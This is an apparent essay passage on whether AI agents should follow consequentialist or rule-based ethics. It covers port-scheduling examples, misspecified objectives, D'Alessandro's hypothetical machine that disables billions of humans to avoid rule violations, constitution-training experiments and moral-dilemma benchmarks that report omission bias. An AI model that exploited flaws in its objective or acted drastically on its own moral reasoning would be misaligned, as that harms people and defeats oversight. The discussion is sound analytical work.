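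Anyone who holds this position needs a relevant difference between the stray and the young man. If Singer is right, species alone isn't one. The young man's refusal doesn't seem to be enough either. A cat can't understand the question, but neither can a newborn baby, and hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may kill an orphaned baby to save five others.

The argument from trust explains part of the difference. Human patients might learn about such a policy and stay away from the hospital, but stray cats don't learn about the vet's policy. The argument also explains why the vet shouldn't use somebody's pet, since owners would take their animals elsewhere. But babies don't learn about hospital policies, and parents would have little reason to fear a rule that applied only to orphans. A rule consequentialist can answer that a simple rule against killing any human being is easier to teach and harder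 to abuse. That answer is plausible for surgeons, but less so for a program that can apply a complicated rule exactly as written.

Another response extends constraints to animals. Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that many animals have rights that we may not override to get a better total. On such a view, the vet has to let the five cats die. This avoids drawing a line between cats and babies, but a strict constraint could also forbid killing one infected animal to protect a herd.

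A consequentialist might instead cite the cat case as evidence that trading one life for five is acceptable once we stop imagining ourselves as the victim. But many people who accept the vet's operation also give little weight to a cat's life, so their judgment is weak evidence about what an agent should do when it gives every life full weight.

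## Whether to build an artificial agent on this standard

Suppose a port commissions a program that decides when each ship may enter and how fast it may travel through the strait outside. Fast ships deliver their goods sooner, but they hit more whales. Waiting ships keep their engines running, and the exhaust makes people in the town ill.

Which of this program's choices would be right is easily confused with which principles the engineers should give it. An act consequentialist answers the first question with the formula. The formula also applies to the second, because choosing a design is an act by the port, so the right design is the one with the best outcome. That might be a program that compares outcomes, or one that enforces a speed limit and has no data about whales.

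If the program had only a speed limit, it would resemble an autopilot, whose designers made it safe without putting moral premises into its calculations. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that James Moor calls such machines *implicit* ethical agents. He calls a machine *explicit* if it uses moral premises to select an option, as the Jeremy program does.

### An argument from clear answers

In *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, Della Foresta (2020) argues that a machine with general intelligence should be an explicit agent with consequentialist premises.

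1. A machine's moral principles must be ones it can compute, and they must give consistent verdicts.
2. They must also give a verdict in every case, because a machine that stops when nobody is supervising it may do great harm.
3. A theory with several basic duties gives no verdict when two equally weighty duties conflict.
4. Consequentialism has only one basic requirement, so it avoids such conflicts.
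5. So consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine's ethics.

His example involves two self-driving cars that can communicate. Car A carries five people, and car B, in the next lane, carries one. A third car, with a human driver, swerves onto the crowded motorway and is about to hit A. If B drives off the road, A can move into B's lane and escape.

| Choice | People affected | People harmed |
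|---|---|---|
| A takes no evasive action | More than 5 | More than 5 |
| A speeds up or brakes sharply | More than 5 | More than 5 |
| B leaves the road and A takes its place | At least 6 | At least 1 |

Della Foresta concludes that the two cars must choose the last option. He calls the example simplistic but thinks it illustrates the crucial point that "there is always an unambiguous right action under Consequentialism".

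The table doesn't support so strong a claim. "At least 1" could mean ten if B hits something when it leaves the road, so the cars need estimates of what would probably happen. They also need a more exact theory. Suppose B is carrying twenty dogs as well as its passenger. All of them will die if B leaves the road, and six people will die if it doesn't. B should leave the road if only humans count, but stay in its lane if a dog's death counts for more than a quarter of a person's.

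Della Foresta leaves the choice between versions of consequentialism for later. The cars have nothing definite to calculate until somebody makes that choice. The theory will then usually give an answer, apart from ties and values that nobody can compare. But other theories can do the same if their designers specify them as fully. A list of duties gives clear answers if it includes an order of priority. Rules that only forbid acts can't conflict as long as the machine has some way of doing nothing. Car A could obey every such rule by taking no evasive action, although five people would be hurt, and a consequentialist would object that the rules give a bad answer rather than no answer.

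Della Foresta also claims that outcomes are best only if all such machines share the impartial standard. If B always protects its own passenger, A loses its best option. That is true here, but B would make way just as reliably if it followed a fixed rule to leave the road whenever doing so puts fewer people in danger. The manufacturer should also consider whether anyone would buy B. If drivers refuse to own a car that might sacrifice them, and keep driving themselves less safely than B would, the impartial design could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

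### What a designer has reason to want

In his essay for Reducing Suffering, Caspar Oesterheld says that victims care only about what a machine does to them, and he extends this point to engineers of every moral view. He suggests that an engineer who rejects consequentialism for herself could still accept it for a machine, since most rival theories have no rules about which principles to build into machines. He also questions whether building a Kantian machine would itself be Kantian.

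The argument gives any designer a good reason to care about what the machine will cause. But a rule against killing plausibly forbids building a device that you know will kill. An engineer who programmed a surgical robot to take a healthy patient's organs couldn't excuse herself by saying that her moral code doesn't mention robots.

A designer who cares only about results still has to find out which program would produce the best results. If a rule-following machine would do less harm than one that compared outcomes, Oesterheld's argument would support building the rule-following one.

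### Mistakes in the stated value

The port's engineers have to write down a ranking of outcomes, and they may get it wrong. For example, they might account for the whales and the cargo but forget that exhaust makes people ill.

| Plan | Value as programmed | Harm to the town, left out | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present timetable | 50 | −5 | 45 |
| Make small changes to the timetable | 60 | −8 | 52 |
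| Have every ship wait beside the town with its engines on | 90 | −100 | −10 |

Despite the mistake, a program limited to small changes would improve matters, but one that could consider any plan would choose the last one and leave the town much worse off. It would choose that plan partly because of the mistake, since a plan scores well if it shifts harm onto something the program doesn't count.

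The danger grows with the number of plans the program compares. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits the mistake. A program that compares 100 plans chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding one. The chance is 63 per cent if it compares 10,000 plans, and more than 99.9 per cent if it compares 100,000.

A definition that covers every sentient being is particularly exposed to this problem. Estimates of a chicken's welfare range differ by a factor of several hundred, and a program may multiply the figure it is given by billions of animals. If that figure is a hundred times too high, a weak program might buy slightly too much ventilation for henhouses, while a very powerful one might reorganise the economy around chickens.

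A defender can fairly point out that the program in the table doesn't meet the consequentialist standard. The standard ranks plans by their actual value, and the last plan is wrong by that ranking. But the port can only install a ranking that someone has written down or a machine has learned, and the standard includes no way to check whether that ranking is correct.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed designing machines to be uncertain about people's objectives, so that they have a reason to seek guidance before they act. In the example, suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.1 to its ranking having left out the harm to the town, and that it can consult the harbourmaster, which lowers the total value by 1. If she says nothing is missing, the program uses the last plan, for a net value of 89. If she mentions the exhaust, it makes only the small changes, for a net value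 of 51.

> Consult first: 0.9 × 89 + 0.1 × 51 = 85.2
>
> Act at once: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80

Consulting is worthwhile here unless the program assigns a probability of more than about 98.4 per cent to its ranking being complete. This remedy makes the consequentialist method safer without replacing it, but it depends on the program assigning a lower probability when the ranking is incomplete, and on somebody knowing the answer. The harbourmaster, who can speak for the town, has no special knowledge of what a collision is like for a whale.

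### Disagreement about the value

Some disputes about the ranking will remain even after everyone has considered everything relevant. Woodgate and Ajmeri give the example of a program that decides when to heat a shared home whose occupants want different things. The port faces the same problem with more at stake. Suppose a lower speed limit would save two whales a year but cause a total loss of 30 among everyone who depends on the ships. The lower limit is worthwhile if a whale's death counts for more than 15. The shipping companies think the figure should be 5, the residents say 20, and a conservation group says 100. The average is about 42, which favours the lower limit. If the port doesn't consult the conservation group, the average falls to 12.5, which is too low to justify the change.

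Some writers conclude that machines shouldn't act on their own where people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension, and that keeping machines out of such cases means losing their benefits. Self-driving cars, for example, could prevent accidents. The reply is persuasive here because the ships will travel at some speed whether or not a program chooses it.

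A consequentialist will object to averaging opinions, because what a whale loses by dying doesn't depend on what shipping companies think. But the engineers have to enter a number, and their own may be no better founded than anyone else's. The companies' opinions also affect the outcome, since the whales gain nothing from a correct figure if the companies have the program switched off. Adrià Moret's worry about a backlash against including animals applies to ports too.

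### When the standard recommends rules

Suppose a program that compares outcomes would do 8 units of good a week, and one that enforces fixed rules would do 5. Over a year, the first would do 156 more units of good. But if a mistake in its ranking of outcomes could lead to a disaster worth −10,000 units, the program with fixed rules is the better choice once the probability of that disaster exceeds about 1.6 per cent a year.

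Oesterheld accepts much of this, and thinks any sufficiently intelligent consequentialist agent will adopt rules as shortcuts. But such an agent can make an exception whenever its estimates favour one. If its ranking leaves out the town, it will tend to make exceptions in just the cases where the town suffers. A program with the rules built in avoids this problem, but it will also hold a ship to the speed limit when an injured sailor on board is bleeding to death.

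*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues for building some rules into AI systems as absolute prohibitions. We may not know what an advanced system's goals are, even if we know it will pursue them effectively. It would be safer if there were some things the system would never do, whatever its goals. On an absolutist view, for example, no number of cured headaches could justify a killing. This is an argument about design, so a consequentialist can accept it and still believe that a killing could be right if it prevented enough headaches.

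### Why rules aren't automatically safe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, thinks that deontology, the rule-based approach on which rightness doesn't depend only on consequences, offers less protection than many people hope. He calls an AI *safe* if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans, and perhaps other sentient beings, and he concentrates on harms as extreme as human extinction. He grants that standard consequentialism recommends dangerous acts, such as sacrificing many human test subjects, whenever they maximize expected value, and he asks whether deontology is any safer.

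Many deontologists think the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit of the same size. D'Alessandro shows how this modest-sounding principle can lead to a drastic conclusion.

1. Having a child brings into existence someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is impermissible unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
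4. The benefits of a typical life, for the person who lives it, are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So it is impermissible to have children.

A deontological machine that accepted this argument might do more than refuse to help anyone have children. On some versions of deontology, an agent should break a rule now if that is the only way to avoid breaking it far more often later. D'Alessandro points out that if such a machine predicted that people would use it to create vast numbers of digital minds, it might disable ten billion humans to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more new beings. A machine that would never break a rule could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and if it were extremely persuasive, it might need to convince only a few leaders.

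Other forms of deontology carry other risks. Some philosophers deny that the deaths of many people are worse than the death of one. If they could save only one of two groups, some of them would toss a coin weighted by the size of each group. A machine that followed this method would have a one-in-three chance of choosing human extinction over the death of half of humanity.

Most deontologists would resist these conclusions. They can deny, for instance, that parents harm a child by creating a life that includes pain if the child is glad to have that life. D'Alessandro acknowledges that ordinary people who found that their favourite theory condoned risking extinction would probably take this as strong evidence against that version of the theory. He worries that a machine might lack the common sense, doubt and social pressure that stop people from acting on an argument that leads to disaster.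 This worry applies equally to consequentialist machines, which might act on a calculation that happy digital minds should replace humanity, even though a person who reached that result would probably suspect a mistake.

Adding absolute safety rules to the theory is difficult. If a machine may not do anything that has *any* chance of causing serious harm, it can do almost nothing. If its designers allow risks below a certain threshold, they must specify what it should do when every option is above the threshold. A machine that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction needs a way to determine which is worse. Another repair is to give harms only, say, twice the weight of benefits. This could make having children permissible, but as D'Alessandro observes, the closer the two weights are, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

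D'Alessandro concludes that when safety and morality conflict and a catastrophe is possible, we should prefer a safe machine to a moral one, partly because extinction is irreversible and safety measures usually aren't. He also argues that to trust a machine's moral judgment, we would need to be confident that we chose the correct principles, that the machine acquired them, that it can apply them, and that its approximations are good enough when it can't apply them exactly. If these conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four hold is about 0.66. Consequentialists have as much reason as anyone to consider this probability, since they rank designs by the value and probability of their results.

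Bernard Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that our part of the universe would be better without us. He thinks we would be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to humanity. An impartial ranking counts such loyalty only as a fact about how people would feel.

### Four written constitutions

Researchers have begun to test what happens when they train a language model on one moral theory instead of another. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. They trained it to be helpful without regard to safety, then trained copies of it on each of four *constitutions*, which are lists of principles, each with ten articles.

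The consequentialist constitution drew on Bentham and Mill, and the deontological one on Kant. The "virtuous" constitution, based on Aristotle's ethics, called for independent judgment, honesty and self-respect. The "subordinate" one, based on Aristotle's account of natural slavery, called for obedience to humans.

The helpful-only model first answered a harmful request, such as one for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. A much larger model then criticised the answer in light of one of the constitutions and rewrote it. The researchers paired the final version with the original request to make a training example. They trained each copy on 1,000 examples, half made this way and half harmless requests for help.

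The harmful requests covered many subjects in *broad* training, and only harassment or only illegal acts in *narrow* training. The researchers wanted to know whether lessons from one subject would carry over to others. They tested every copy on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful, which was 92.1% before any safety training.

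| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

Every constitution made the model much safer, even on subjects the researchers had removed from its training. After broad training, the virtuous model was the safest and the subordinate model the least safe, and the other two did not differ significantly. The consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone, but third safest after training on illegal acts.

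The results on unfamiliar subjects were just as mixed. Among the models trained only on harassment, the consequentialist one gave harmful answers about chemical and biological weapons least often (31.9 per cent, against 36.7 for the deontological model and 44.3 for each of the others). Among those trained only on illegal acts, the consequentialist model gave harmful answers to 24.4 per cent of requests for misinformation, compared with 13.3 for the virtuous model and 15.2 for the deontological one.

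The small gaps between models may not be reliable. Del Pinal and colleagues collected five answers to each request and treated them as independent trials in their significance tests, although a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. If the sample is counted as 240 requests instead, the consequentialist model's 3.5-point lead after harassment training could easily be due to chance. They also report only one trained copy for each combination of constitution and training, so their results don't show how much retraining would change the rankings.

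In a second test, the researchers looked for the distinctive beliefs of each theory by asking the models whether they would say each of 360 statements, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". There were 100 statements each on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and 60 on deference to authority. Some statements expressed a view and others opposed it, so rejecting an opposing statement counted as agreement with the view.

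| Training | Agreement with utilitarianism (%) | Agreement with deontology (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 61 | 63 |
| Consequentialist, broad | 82 | 13 |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84 | 32 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 75 | 56 |
| Deontological, broad | 16 | 63 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35 | 96 |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 60 | 94 |

None of the training examples resembled these statements. A model trained only on consequentialist refusals to help with harassment still agreed with utilitarianism 84 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had learned more than a general habit of refusing.

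To compare the constitutions, the researchers calculated how far training moved each model towards its own theory relative to the other three:

> score = change in agreement with its own theory − average change in agreement with the other three

After broad training, the consequentialist model scored 49.1, the deontological model 20.4, the subordinate model 16.7 and the virtuous model −0.4. On average across the two kinds of narrow training, the deontological model scored 37.5, the consequentialist model 33.9 and the other two below 4. The virtuous model had little room to improve, because the original model already agreed with 93 per cent of the statements about virtue. A model could also score above zero without moving towards its theory. Agreement with deontology stayed at 63 per cent after broad deontological training, and the model scored 20.4 only because it agreed less with everything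 else.

### What the experiment leaves untested

None of this shows whether the consequentialist model would choose the option with the best outcome. All four constitutions led to a refusal to help ruin the co-worker's reputation, for different stated reasons. As the researchers point out, refusing harmful requests is right under every reasonable moral theory. To test whether a model weighs outcomes, they would need cases where the theories disagree and only the outcomes vary. For example, they could ask the model to schedule ships and check whether it chose a different speed when the number of whales doubled.

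The consequentialist constitution wouldn't settle such a case. It allows total or average welfare, with or without priority for the worse off. It also permits satisficing, and rightness can be based on actual, foreseeable or even intended consequences. It refers to "all persons' welfare" and mentions all sentient beings only as one possible wider community. Two language models rated its faithfulness to consequentialism at ten out of ten, and it is a good summary of the whole family of theories, but it doesn't give a machine a single quantity to maximize.

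The subordinate model's poor results matter to anyone who would prefer a machine that simply obeys. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) compared virtuous and subordinate models more directly in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*. They found that training a model to be subordinate made it less willing to endorse or adopt behavior that would threaten humanity if a very powerful AI adopted it, but also made it easier for a user to get the model to do ordinary kinds of harm.

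### How language models answer moral dilemmas

Other researchers have asked models about cases in which consequentialists and their opponents do disagree. Marraffini and colleagues built the *Greatest Good Benchmark* (2024) from a psychological scale that measures two separate parts of utilitarian thinking: willingness to make large sacrifices for strangers, and willingness to harm an innocent person to help several others. Most of the fifteen models tested strongly favoured the sacrifices and rejected the harm. A consistent act utilitarian would accept both, so these models' answers were closer to those of a very generous person who believes in constraints on harming people.

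"Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making" (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with the best overall result, they had a stronger *omission bias*, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would turn out better.

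In a second study, they found that most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was put. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet. The options and outcomes are the same in both versions, so a model that answers this way can't be ranking the options by outcome. A further comparison suggested that the biases came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. All these models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may answer differently.

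A model's answers can also depend on whether it works alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models were more willing to accept harming one person to benefit others after discussing a dilemma as a group. If the port used several programs that consulted one another, testing each one separately might not show what they would do together.

Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) created AnimalHarmBench, which contains 1,850 questions based on the titles of Reddit posts and 2,500 more that combine fifty kinds of animals with fifty situations. To test a language model, other models judge whether each of its answers makes harm to animals more or less likely. The results differed considerably between the models tested and between kinds of animals. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model gives animals equal consideration.

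### What developers have published

Two leading developers have published the principles they want their models to follow, and neither has adopted the consequentialist definition. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules. It asks Claude to weigh many considerations, including the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally, but gives no formula for doing so. It treats ethics as an open field of inquiry and doesn't commit Claude to any single theory.

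Anthropic adds a short list of *hard constraints*, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is not supposed to weigh these against other considerations. They limit what Claude itself does but don't require it to stop others from doing the same things, so they are agent-relative, like the surgeon's duty not to kill. Anthropic points out that Claude can always obey them all at once by refusing to act. This answers Della Foresta's worry about conflicting duties, but it has the drawback illustrated by his example of the two cars.

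The constitution also covers a version of D'Alessandro's case, in which a machine breaks a rule now to avoid breaking it more often later. Under it, Claude should keep to a hard constraint even if someone will retrain it to violate one later as a result. An act consequentialist would call that choice wrong whenever the later violations would be worse. The same consequentialist might still approve of Anthropic writing the instruction, because a model that breaks rules based on its own predictions could do enormous damage when those predictions are wrong.

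The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec keep the company's models further from the consequentialist standard. The models may consider the benefit of humanity when they interpret their principles, but they should not act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs them to, because OpenAI thinks humans should decide what is truly beneficial. A model that followed this rule while running the port's traffic would presumably slow the ships to save whales only if the port told it to.
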